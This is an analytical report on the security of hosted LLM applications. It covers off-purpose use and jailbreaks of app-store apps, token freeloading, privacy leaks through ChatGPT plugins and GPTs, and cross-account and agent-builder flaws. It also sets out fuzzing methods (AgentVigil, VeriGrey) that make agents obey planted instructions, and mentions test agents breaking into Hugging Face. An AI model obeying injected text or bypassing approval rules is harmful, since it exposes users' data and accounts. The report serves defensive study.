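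Using automation or deception could change that. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a case about a database of insurance quotes, a federal appeals court said that collecting quotes in bulk with a bot might be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote on a public website. AI companies now make similar complaints about distillation. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If the accusations are true, the fraudulent accounts might matter for the same reason as the Florida NPI, even though any customer could have received the same answers.

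### Proving that a competitor used the secret

xAI's case against OpenAI shows how much a plaintiff needs to know before it sues. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. She found that xAI hadn't alleged enough facts to show misappropriation by OpenAI itself. The case had nothing to do with prompts, but OpenEvidence's reliance on "information and belief" invited a similar objection.

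If xAI's case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen material. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses this problem. The planner's developers could face it too if they noticed that a competitor's planner also never offers a change shorter than twelve minutes. The competitor could have taken the rule from a leaked prompt, inferred it from the original planner's routes or learned it independently from missed connections, and its planner's answers would look the same in each case.

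To find out, the developers would need to see inside the competitor's application. OpenEvidence asked the court for all versions of Pathway's source code, its revision history and its internal messages. Pathway called this request an attempt to take over a competitor's technology. If the case had continued, the judge might have had to decide how much of its hidden configuration Pathway must disclose to a competitor that couldn't yet show that anything had been taken.

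## Using a hosted application for tasks it was not built for

An outsider can exploit the travel planner without learning anything about its configuration. The chat window on the booking site accepts any text, so a visitor could ask for help with a Python exercise instead of asking about a train to Ghent. If the planner answers, the visitor gets free help and the two-person firm pays the model provider for it.

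One study found that most popular app-store applications would do tasks unrelated to their purpose. Another counted hundreds of public software projects that turn free AI services into general-purpose APIs. Neither measured operators' losses, so the evidence on cost comes from one company that was attacked and from analysts' estimates.

### The capability space

Ordinary software does only what somebody wrote it to do, but an application built on a language model starts with a wide range of abilities, and its developer has to rule out the unwanted ones. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls the tasks that remain the application's capability space.

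In this definition, T is the set of tasks the developer intends, M is the model and C is the developer's constraints. P_M((a, t) | C) is the probability that M, under constraints C, completes task t when a user sends input a. This probability should be above zero for every task in T and zero for every other task. A system prompt can rarely reduce it to zero for those other tasks, because it makes unwanted answers less likely but not impossible.

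The paper describes three ways for the boundary to fail:

- In a capability downgrade, the application gets worse at its own job. The paper's example is a cryptocurrency firm that uses a model to audit its operators' actions. A dishonest operator words an input so that the auditor passes a theft as normal.
- In a capability upgrade, the application does jobs outside its purpose but stays within the model's safety rules. In early 2025 the social network Rednote added a translator for Americans arriving from TikTok, and users got it to carry out other tasks.
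- In a capability jailbreak, the safety rules fail too. The paper illustrates this with a $10 translation app that agrees to explain how to make a bomb.

The Python exercise would be an upgrade, while the line about a hotel planted in the station notices would cause a downgrade. The customer would lose a night's sleep and the firm would lose some trust, but the model bill would hardly change.

### Testing 199 popular applications

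Zhang and colleagues picked the 50 most popular applications on each of four platforms: the GPT Store, Coze, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder. They could test 199 of the 200. These accounted for between 47% and 73% of user activity on their platforms.

The researchers sorted applications into 20 categories, such as law, shopping and weather, and gave each one tasks from the other categories. Some tasks came from the sample questions that applications show new users, and GPT-4o wrote others. The researchers also asked ten everyday questions, such as how many seasons a year has. GPT-4o then judged whether the application had completed each task. Volunteers checked 300 of its judgements and agreed with 283. Some errors came from image tasks, where GPT-4o accepted a written description in place of a picture.

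An application counted as upgraded only if it could do tasks from at least 15 categories. It counted as jailbroken if it completed one harmful task, and as having resisted only if it refused three times.

| Result | GPT Store | Coze | AgentBuilder | Poe | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 199 |
| Answered everyday questions | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 | 172 (86%) |
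| Upgraded | 49 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 144 (72%) |
| Did a harmful task when asked directly | 0 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 17 (9%) |
| Did a harmful task under jailbreak methods | 46 | 47 | 47 | 38 | 178 (89%) |

The upgrade figures for AgentBuilder and Poe come from the paper's own table, and its text has them the other way round.

The 89% figure overstates the problem because the paper defines a jailbroken application as one that will do anything, but its test counted any application that did one harmful thing. On the GPT Store, 60% of the applications failed against only one of the attack prompts. The upgrade threshold is stricter, so an application that wrote code for everyone but did nothing else outside its purpose would not count as upgraded.

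It is also unclear how many developers wanted a limit. Of the 11,176 AgentBuilder prompts that the researchers could read, 43% contained no restrictions. A GPT that writes code costs its developer nothing because OpenAI runs the model, and the user could have asked ChatGPT for the same code. The 72% is good evidence that limits are weak, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money.

The 17 applications that did harmful tasks on request may have done so because of how their developers prompted them. The researchers tested this on their own applications and found that a prompt telling the model never to refuse a user can override its safety training.

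The study tested downgrades on six small open models, not on the 199 applications. It gave the models 2,790 pairs of inputs, one plain and one containing misleading text, such as a résumé with an instruction to praise the candidate. The misleading text produced a wrong answer in 24% to 36% of pairs, depending on the model. These models are far weaker than the models a commercial auditor would run on in late 2026.

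### Freeloading as software

Software can automate the tedious work of asking a shopping bot for code. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) studies projects that repackage the free access a company offers through its own website or program as an independent API, against the company's terms. A coding tool can then use the free service as if it had a paid account.

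The team searched GitHub and examined 5,032 candidate projects. A project qualified if it drew on a free product, offered an API to other software, and passed requests and answers between the two. A coding agent traced these connections in the source code, and the researchers then reviewed every project it kept. Together with an earlier set collected by hand, this gave 513 projects drawing on 64 services. In a sample of 100 rejected projects, two qualified, which suggests roughly 90 misses among all the rejected projects, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

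Open-source developers publish these projects, 93% of which date from 2026 and almost half from August to October. Few have attracted much interest. The median project has one star (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and ten projects hold 89% of all the stars. The study doesn't count users or requests.

Some people also sell this kind of access. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a service that pays for its customers' prompts with free sign-up credits from cloud companies. A configuration error exposed nearly 900 active users, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Okta sells sign-in security, so it has a reason to publicise the problem.

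More than half of the 513 projects use the web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. The main victims are therefore large model providers, and the study provides little evidence of how often anyone targets an application as small as the planner.

Chipotle's support bot, Pepper, is on the list of 64. According to *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Chipotle said in April that a viral screenshot of Pepper writing code was fake, and that the bot didn't use generative AI. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers later connected Pepper to a coding program, and that the company quickly changed the bot to stop them. The screenshot may have been fake, but the claim that Pepper didn't use generative AI is hard to reconcile with the developers' later use of it.

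Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a public chatbot this way is unlikely to count as hacking. One of them saw more risk in the project's instructions for doing the same to other companies.

### What it costs the operator

Hou and colleagues don't estimate costs. The most detailed account of them is in *Protecting against token theft* by Vercel, a website hosting company. In April 2026, traffic to the chatbot on Vercel's documentation pages rose to about ten times the normal level. At the peak of 1,300 requests a minute, the bill would have passed $10,000 a day. Each request cost only about half a cent, so the high bill would have come from the number of requests.

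A support bot may also face a slow drain that nobody notices. A customer asking about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, by one security specialist's estimate in *AI token freeloaders*, while a programming request uses over 2,000. If a share f of conversations are off-task and each costs k times as much as a normal one, their share of the bill is:

fk / (1 − f + fk)

With f at 5% and k at 10, the formula gives 34%. This fits with a suggestion by an analyst in the same article that 5% to 8% of traffic could consume a quarter or more of the budget. But the 5% is a guess, and another expert in the article doubts that many people would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. A third points out that large companies often have flat-rate contracts or run their own models, so extra questions add little to the bill.

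*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that criminals who steal a company's model credentials can do far more damage, in some cases running up charges above $100,000 in a day.

### Limits a developer can set

The easiest defence is a system prompt that restricts what the application will do. Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt with and without restrictions on all four platforms. The restrictions cut out-of-scope tasks by 5% to 80%. In the best case, on AgentBuilder, an application went from doing 15 of 21 kinds of out-of-scope task to doing three. The same restrictions were much less effective on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model available on Poe.

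Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how much such restrictions hinder legitimate users. They set up 21 single-purpose agents and sent them on-topic questions, plain off-topic questions, and off-topic questions disguised as on-topic ones. For some models, they also followed each user message with a reminder to return to the system prompt.

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
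|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 with reminder | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reminder | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |

The reminder made Flash-Lite, a cheap model, very hard to misuse, but Flash-Lite then turned away 43% of the people it was supposed to help. The two strongest of these 2025 models refused nearly everything off-topic with little effect on ordinary users. A developer could therefore solve much of the problem by paying for a better model, though each off-topic answer that got through would then cost more.

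A separate filter can check each message before the main model sees it, but accurate filtering is difficult. In *Fence* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly classified 72% of messages as on or off topic. A filter that approved everything would have scored 77%, because 154 of the 200 test messages were acceptable. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports better results from a filter built for production use, though operators still have to choose between wrongly approving more messages and wrongly blocking more. Out of 2,000 turns, one configuration wrongly approved 20 and wrongly blocked 82, while another wrongly approved 47 and wrongly blocked 36.

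A filter would block some customers with reasonable requests. Someone whose train was cancelled might ask the planner to draft a refund claim, which isn't route planning but is something a booking site would want to help with. A filter that runs a second model also adds to the cost and may delay every reply.

Fixed input and output formats prevent off-purpose use more reliably than topic checks do. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 27 applications failed to answer everyday questions, and they rarely did other tasks outside their purpose. One ran an IQ test with a set series of questions, and another produced a picture whatever the user typed. A third ignored any question that wasn't about driving holidays, but similar topic checks failed in other applications because they relied on the model to enforce them. If a train journey planner accepted only two stations and a time, and returned only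 trains, users couldn't get it to write Python, but a customer who had just had a hip operation also couldn't tell it that they needed to avoid stairs.

A spending limit caps the loss from misuse but doesn't prevent it. Limiting the number of requests works poorly because an agent can do a lot of work on a single request. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) cites an experiment in which attackers inflated an agent's output up to 658-fold. tianpan.co's *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (2026) recommends limiting tokens instead, counting output tokens more heavily, allowing short bursts and setting a daily ceiling for each account. A legitimate user with a large task, such as planning a family's three-week train trip across Europe, might still hit that ceiling. A single ceiling for the whole application would be worse, since one abuser could use it up and shut the application down for everyone.

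To set limits for each account, the booking site could make visitors log in or answer only people who have bought a ticket. But many visitors would leave rather than sign up to ask one question. Requiring a login also doesn't stop a determined freeloader. Hou and colleagues found that 19% of the connections they traced could choose or switch between several accounts, and they cite a Stripe analysis in which 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies were suspected of multiple-account abuse.

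### Controls that depend on the host

Vercel gives the clearest report of a countermeasure working. Limiting requests from each internet address had failed because the attackers spread their requests over many home connections. Vercel credits a hidden test that checks every request for signs of automation. The test blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes, and traffic returned to normal within 24 hours. Vercel sells this test and doesn't report how many real visitors it turned away.

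Checking every request prevents an attacker from spreading the cost of getting past one check over many requests. If getting past a check costs c and one pass is good for n requests, the attacker pays c/n per request. A check at login makes n very large, while a check on every request keeps it at 1.

The two-person firm could add such a test on its own server, but a store would have to run it for any application published there.

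Only the platform can see that one person is using 50 accounts across many applications. Hou and colleagues recommend that providers watch for this, limit the reuse of login credentials, and check that a user qualifies for free access each time the model runs. They tested none of these measures. Each could catch innocent people, such as students who share a university's internet address or someone who moves between a phone and a laptop. Monitoring across accounts also requires the platform to track its users more closely.

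Platforms could also stop giving applications tools they don't need. GPTs came with web search and image generation switched on, which helps explain why they did so many unrelated jobs. On AgentBuilder, Zhang and colleagues found 258 applications with Baidu's map tool and judged that 117 of them didn't need it, including one for divorce advice. Removing the tool from those 117 would barely affect their users.

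## Third-party services and shared infrastructure in ChatGPT

An application's tools can also send a user's words to another company. Suppose the two-person firm publishes its travel planner in ChatGPT as a custom GPT and connects it to an outside timetable service. A customer asks how to get from Lyon to Ghent and mentions her recent hip operation. ChatGPT sends the timetable service a request, receives a list of trains and writes a reply. The customer sees only the reply, so she doesn't know whether the request mentioned her operation, whether the service kept that information, or who else has it now.

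ChatGPT is a second black box, because neither the customer nor the firm can inspect the servers that run the planner. In 2026 outside researchers found several faults there, one of which let a ChatGPT session on one account obtain email from a Gmail account connected to a different ChatGPT account. OpenAI has since repaired the faults.

### From plugins to apps

OpenAI has changed the way outside firms connect to ChatGPT several times. It began in March 2023 with plugins, each of which linked ChatGPT to a developer's own server. Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, collected all 1,038 plugins in OpenAI's store before it closed in April 2024. They also built a test plugin and recorded its traffic to see how a call worked:

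1. The developer gives OpenAI a file with the plugin's name, description, legal documents and interface.
2. ChatGPT reads the user's message and uses the description to decide whether the plugin would help.
3. ChatGPT takes the values that the interface asks for from the message and sends them to the developer's server.
4. The server returns structured data, which ChatGPT turns into an ordinary reply.

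For a question about the weather in New York on 7 June, the developer's server gets a place and a date.

Custom GPTs, introduced in November 2023, kept this design. Each outside service has a schema that lists the requests it accepts and their fields. If a timetable service has fields only for two stations and a date, ChatGPT sends it nothing about the traveller's hip operation, but it could reasonably mention in a free-text field that the traveller can't manage stairs.

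OpenAI also let users connect email, calendars and cloud storage to ChatGPT. It now calls these connections "apps", according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and it opened a directory of apps in December 2025. On 29 September 2026 it announced that companies such as Adobe could offer their software inside ChatGPT. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reposition ChatGPT as an app store for AI.

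Connected accounts expose much more data. The weather plugin received a few words the user had just typed, whereas a connected mailbox can hold years of messages, many from people who have never used ChatGPT. Some of these messages may come from an attacker. The security company Radware warned that instructions hidden in an incoming email could divert ChatGPT from its task when it read the mailbox, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

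Custom GPTs apparently remained in use alongside the apps. In *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, Divya (2026) lists custom GPT configurations among the places where an attacker could have planted instructions to exploit a flaw made public in September 2026.

### What users could check

OpenAI's rules let users see the name, description and legal documents that a plugin's developer had filed, but not the interface or login settings. Users could therefore find out what a plugin was for, but not which details it would take from their messages. For 271 of the 1,038 plugins, the links to the legal documents didn't open.

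The plugins also had security flaws that no user would have noticed in a chat. Yan, Wan and colleagues found 173 plugins with broken access control, meaning the server didn't properly check whether a caller was entitled to what it requested. Another 368 could leak developers' credentials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it counts interface addresses along with keys and access tokens, and an address is usually much less sensitive than a key.

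Custom GPTs asked for the user's consent before they called an outside service. According to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, users usually did not know why the GPT was making the call or which data it would send. They could also open a "Privacy settings" window, which listed each outside service's domain with a link to its privacy policy but did not show which data had been sent.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, built GPTs-ThirdSpy, a program that opens this window and copies its contents. They ran it on the 500 most popular GPTs. It found that 409 used no outside service, 79 used one, and 12 used two or more, so 91 GPTs (18%) could send data elsewhere. The paper's introduction gives this number as 109, but in its results 109 is the number of outside domains.

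The program then followed each privacy policy link:

| Result | Links |
|---|---|
| Opened | 92 |
| Broken | 9 |
| Led only to the company's homepage | 5 |
| Timed out | 2 |
| Server error | 2 |

These counts add up to 110, so one must be slightly off. One broken link was a placeholder the developer had never replaced. About one link in six failed to produce a policy, and the researchers left checking the accuracy of the other policies for later.

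OpenAI required a link but, by the researchers' account, didn't review what it led to. In its 2024 guidance on GPTs, the company warned that it "does not independently verify the API provider's privacy and security practices" and advised people to use only providers they trusted. The planner's customer would have had to decide whether to trust a timetable company she had never heard of, based on its domain name and perhaps its privacy policy.

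OpenAI can check an app before listing it in a directory. A reviewer can catch a dead link or a field that collects too much data, but can't see what the developer's server will do with that data after the app is listed.

### What GPTs collected

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, published in June 2025, also measured what data GPTs collected. The researchers tested the GPTs between July and October 2024, so their results don't describe the apps in OpenAI's current directory. They drew 10,000 GPTs from a list of 100,000, including heavily used, moderately used and little-used ones.

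When a user opened one of these GPTs, the traffic between the browser and ChatGPT normally included the schemas of the GPT's third-party services. The researchers captured these schemas and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to classify the requested fields as personal, conversational, financial or health information. They then used the model to assess whether each GPT needed the data it requested.

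| Stage | GPTs |
|---|---|
| Tested | 10,000 |
| Connected to outside services | 1,568 |
| Collected conversational information | 738 |
| Checked for unnecessary collection | 1,293 |
| Flagged by the model | 18 |
| Confirmed by hand | 8 |

The 738 GPTs are 47% of those with outside services. This figure is better read as the share that could send a user's own wording to another company than as the share that misused data. The study counts any user question or prompt as conversational information, including the queries a search service needs to work. OpenAI prohibited GPTs from collecting payment card details and security information such as passwords, but a free-text field can pick these up if a user types them.

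Six of the eight confirmed GPTs collected an email address that the task didn't require. Three of them made the field optional but passed on the address if the user gave one. Another, which made online résumés, also asked users to choose a password, even though the service then generated its own. Many people reuse passwords, so the service may have received passwords to users' other accounts.

The eight confirmed cases are probably an undercount. The researchers confirmed a case by triggering the outside service, and they tried this only for the 18 GPTs the model had flagged. Four of those services were unreachable and one required an account. Four other flags were false alarms, which suggests that the model also missed some real cases, but the researchers did not check a sample of the GPTs it had not flagged.

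To judge whether a GPT needed an email address, the researchers had to know its developer's instructions, which they had from the system prompts they extracted in the first half of the study. If the developers had kept their prompts secret, this privacy check would have been much harder. An outside auditor can't tell from secrecy alone whether a developer is collecting more data than the GPT needs.

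The schemas showed what data each service requested, but not whether the service later kept, sold or deleted it. A service that asked only for a date and two stations might still have sold every request it received.

### A channel between accounts

ChatGPT can write and run code for a user in a container, a temporary workspace on OpenAI's servers that is supposed to keep the user's files separate from other users' files. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security researcher's account, describes an early fault in which the GPTs a person used shared one container, so GPTs from different developers could read or overwrite one another's files. Different users still had separate containers. OpenAI fixed the fault in May 2024.

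On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, published a way around that separation, which Alexey Bukhteyev had found. When code in a container needed extra software packages, OpenAI routed the request through an internal package store rather than connecting the container directly to the internet. Containers from different accounts could all attach data to items in this store and read data that others had attached, so two containers that couldn't contact each other directly could exchange messages through it. The fullest account in the press is TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

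The channel could expose a victim's data only if the victim's ChatGPT followed the attacker's instructions, which could reach it in a shared conversation, a prompt the victim had copied, or a custom GPT. ChatGPT would then act with the victim's permissions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*, notes that the damage depended on what that session could already reach. This included at least the conversation and, with connected apps, could have included files in Google Drive, messages in Microsoft Teams or code on GitHub.

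Check Point's published demonstration was narrower. The researchers wrote data from one account's container and read it from another's. They then had ChatGPT fetch email from a connected Gmail account and deliver it to the attacker's session while answering the victim's question as usual. The only sign was a label beside the answer, and medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that it appeared in the log only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

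OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the package store out of service. Check Point also connects the store with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own test agents. According to medianet, Check Point had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in, and traces both to the same internal service. If Check Point's own account is right, the weakness had consequences outside a researcher's test.

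Earlier in the year, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described another fault in the containers, a route to the public internet that bypassed ChatGPT's usual restrictions. A malicious prompt, or a GPT whose developer had built it for the purpose, could have used this route to send out a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the fault on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

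This earlier fault also weakened the main privacy check available to users of custom GPTs, the "Privacy settings" window, which listed the services that a developer had declared. Yan, Yu and colleagues reasonably regarded the 409 GPTs that declared none as more self-contained, but a malicious GPT among them could have used the hidden route without any service appearing in the window.

### A link that built an agent

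The Agent Builder flaw didn't depend on containers. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents let employees create an agent by describing it in ordinary language. The agent can use work accounts such as Outlook, Slack and SharePoint, and run on a schedule. Normally the employee reviews the agent, decides which actions need approval, and chooses when to publish it.

Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, reports in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) that an attacker's link could take over this whole process. Zenity calls the flaw AgentForger and explains that the builder treated text inside the link as the employee's first instruction and began work as soon as the page opened. In its test, one click produced a working agent that took orders from the attacker, used the employee's accounts and no longer asked for approval. ChatGPT showed no new consent screen because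 the employee had already authorised the accounts for other purposes.

The attack worked only on someone who was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents, had already connected at least one account, and clicked the link. Zenity's announcement accurately describes a broader risk to any organisation that used the product with connected accounts, but exposure to the flaw does not mean that an organisation lost data. Zenity demonstrated a dozen scenarios in which its agents collected files and credentials, impersonated employees and sent phishing messages to colleagues. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports no detected abuse.

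Zenity reported the issue to OpenAI on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and on 8 June removed the part of the link that carried instructions. Zenity published its findings on 23 July.

The repair dealt with one of two causes Zenity Labs identified. The other was that a plain-language instruction to the builder could change security settings, including the rule that an agent must ask before it sends an email. Zenity doesn't report a change to this part of the design. If the builder still works this way, planted text that reached it by another route might switch off the approval rule and have a similar effect. OpenAI could require the employee to loosen approvals by hand, outside the conversation, which would take a few seconds for each new agent.

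### Who could notice, and who could repair

A fifth fault became known in October 2026. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could give the person who created it access to the reader's private conversations.

| Fault | What the user had to do | What the attacker could reach | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs sharing a container | Use several GPTs with files | Files from the user's other GPTs | May 2024 |
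| Hidden route to the internet | Enter a malicious prompt or use a malicious GPT | Messages and uploaded files | 20 February 2026 |
| Agent Builder link | Click a link | Connected work accounts | 8 June 2026 |
| Shared package store | Use a prompt, conversation or GPT with planted instructions | Whatever the session could reach | By September 2026 |
| Shared conversation page | Open a link | Private conversations | 26 October 2026 |

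People do most of these things every day. Users had little chance of noticing the channel between accounts, because the visible answer was normal and the label came too late. The Agent Builder flaw was perhaps easier to spot, since the builder opened in the employee's own browser and anyone watching the page might have seen it working. But the finished agent kept running after the employee closed the page.

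App developers were in no better position. If an attacker had used the package store against a customer of the travel planner, the two-person firm would have had no record of it, because the exchange took place inside OpenAI's systems. The operator of a connected mailbox would have seen ChatGPT make a request using permission the user had given. Neither could have moved its customers off the shared store or changed how the builder read a link.

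Outside researchers still found the faults by testing ChatGPT as customers, but they couldn't establish whether anyone else had already exploited them. That would require the host's own logs, so a user who reads that nobody exploited a fault has to trust either the host's search of those logs or the lack of any public report.

Central control also let OpenAI deliver repairs quickly. It closed the Agent Builder flaw for every customer four days after learning of it, and customers didn't have to install anything. If each company had run its own copy of the software, some would still have been using the old version months later.

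Users can limit the damage from a fault they don't know about by connecting fewer accounts. Someone who had never linked Gmail to ChatGPT couldn't have lost email through the package store, and the Agent Builder flaw couldn't have affected an employee with no connected accounts. However, ChatGPT can't search a mailbox or update a calendar that isn't connected, and people connect accounts for those features.

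Developers can request less data, for example by choosing a timetable service that accepts only two stations and a date. But the customer's message about her operation is still in her ChatGPT history, where the firm cannot protect it.

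## Testing and guarding an agent from the outside

The researchers who found ChatGPT's faults had only the access of ordinary customers. A company that wants to use someone else's agent starts with much the same access. Before the booking site embeds the travel planner, it might want to know whether a line planted in a page of station notices could make the planner steer customers to a particular hotel. This would be indirect prompt injection, and the site can't assess the risk by reading the planner's code or instructions, because it doesn't have them.

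A customer with only black-box access to an agent can still test its planner. The findings depend on whether the customer sees the planner's tool calls or only its answers. The customer's options for dealing with a weakness depend mostly on who runs the tools.

### Fuzzing

If one planted line fails, another with different wording might still work. Software testers deal with this kind of problem by fuzzing. A fuzzer is a program that takes a few sample inputs, called seeds, changes them slightly, runs the target on each new version and records the ones that cause a failure. OSS-Fuzz, which does this for open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

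A black-box fuzzer records only whether an input caused a failure. A grey-box fuzzer also records which parts of the target's code each input reached. If an input reaches new code, the grey-box fuzzer keeps it as a seed even if nothing failed, since changing it further might cause a failure. For an agent, the input is planted text, and a failure is a run in which the agent follows the instructions in that text.

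### Searching with only success or failure

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box fuzzer for agents. The fuzzer plants an instruction in text the agent will read, then checks whether it worked, for example by looking in the inbox that should have received a stolen message. It gets no other information about the run.

That is very little to go on at the start of a search, when most tests fail and all the failures look alike. AgentVigil therefore begins with a collection of attack templates from earlier research and online sources. It scores each template by the share of test tasks on which it succeeds, and adds a bonus for tasks that no earlier template had managed. To choose which template to change next, it uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form gives each template the value

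s + √(2 ln N / n)

where s is the template's average score, n is how often the search has tried it and N is the total number of tries. After 100 tries, a template with a score of 0.6 that has had 20 of them gets 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28. One with a score of 0.5 that has had only two gets 0.5 + 2.15 = 2.65, so the search tries the second one next. A small language model then shortens, expands or rewords the chosen template, combines it with another, or writes something similar.

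The researchers ran AgentVigil on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, banking, travel bookings and workplace messages, and VWA-adv simulates an agent that browses websites.

| Attack | AgentDojo, agent on o3-mini | VWA-adv, agent on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own handwritten attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting collection | 63% | 54% |
| AgentVigil after ten rounds of search | 71% | 70% |

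On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 points of improvement came from the starting collection and eight from the search. The search was short, with three new templates in each round, so a longer one might have found more. Still, a buyer with a small budget would probably gain more from a good collection of known attacks than from a clever search.

The results also depended heavily on the model. The five best templates from the o3-mini search succeeded on 65% of new AgentDojo tasks when the agent ran on o3-mini, but on 19% with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The handwritten attacks did better on the last two models.

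### Searching with the tool calls

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of the agent's tool calls by wrapping each tool in a few lines of code that log its name and arguments. The paper explains that the usual grey-box record of code branches doesn't suit an agent. The model chooses the action, so the agent's code can run in the same way whether the agent reads a file or overwrites it.

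If a planted text fails but leads to a sequence of tool calls that no earlier test produced, VeriGrey keeps the text as a seed. It makes one new version of the seed for each of three things: a tool that no earlier test triggered, a new step from one tool to another, and a new overall sequence. Suppose a planted notice gets the planner to look up a hotel, but the planner still returns an ordinary route. A black-box fuzzer would record only a failure, but VeriGrey would keep the notice as a seed if the sequence of calls was new.

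VeriGrey also rewrites its seeds differently. It gives a language model the failed text, the tool log and a guess at the user's task, and has the model rewrite the text to make the unwanted action look like part of that task. The researchers call this context bridging.

They tested VeriGrey on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks, running the agent up to 100 times per task. The figures below show the share of the attacker's goals that the agent carried out at least once.

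| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

AgentVigil's code wasn't public at the time, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the black-box fuzzer in this comparison as a simpler program inspired by it. Their fuzzer keeps every text as a seed and changes each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring or tree search. The comparison therefore doesn't show that VeriGrey beats AgentVigil. Their results on AgentDojo are similar, at 71% for AgentVigil with o3-mini and 70.7% for VeriGrey with GPT-4.1, but the models, starting texts and budgets differed.

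### What the extra visibility bought

Most of VeriGrey's lead came from the rewriting. The researchers switched off each of its two main features in turn on GPT-4.1, and together with the black-box fuzzer this gives four combinations:

| Rewriting | Without the tool record | With the tool record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Fitted to the user's task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

The better kind of rewriting added between 22 and 27 points, more than the tool record, which added about six points with ordinary rewriting and 11 with the better kind. A tester could use the better rewriting without seeing tool calls, because it needs only a reasonable guess at what the user asked for. The top-left figure comes from a separate program, so small differences in that program's design may account for some of the gap.

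The tool record mattered more for difficult goals, such as those that need many steps, and raised attack success on the benchmark's hard goals from 21.6% to 43.3%. A long attack can fail at any of several steps, and the record shows how far it got. Buyers may therefore lose little by testing without the record if their agent only looks things up, but they could miss about half of the hardest attacks if it moves money or edits files.

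VeriGrey also outperformed the black-box fuzzer on a real product, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, reaching nine of ten attack goals compared with the fuzzer's six. The three extra goals involved files outside the agent's assigned working folder.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that loads skills written by strangers, with ten skills that already contained malicious instructions. OpenClaw followed the instructions in only one. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, using at most 20 runs for each, it followed them in all ten on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. This test had no black-box comparison, but it shows how misleading it can be to try only attacks already in circulation.

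VeriGrey needs the agent's code to log tool calls and to insert text into a tool's results. The booking site doesn't have the planner's code. If the planner ran on Coze, whose API returns tool calls to the caller, the site could perhaps use those calls to build a similar fuzzer, as long as it could also get the planner to read a page the site controlled. Neither team tried this on a commercial platform.

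### Checking that the model hasn't changed

Because success rates vary so much between models, a test result applies only to the model the agent was running on. A vendor could pass a buyer's tests with a strong model and then switch to a cheaper one without telling anyone.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to detect such a switch from the agent's tool calls. The auditor asks the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a field of a tool. Models divide text into tokens differently, so some copy the string correctly and others produce malformed data that the tool rejects. The agent then receives the error message and tries again, and models also differ in how they retry. The larger of two Llama models usually repaired the formatting, while the smaller one often cut the string short and failed again.

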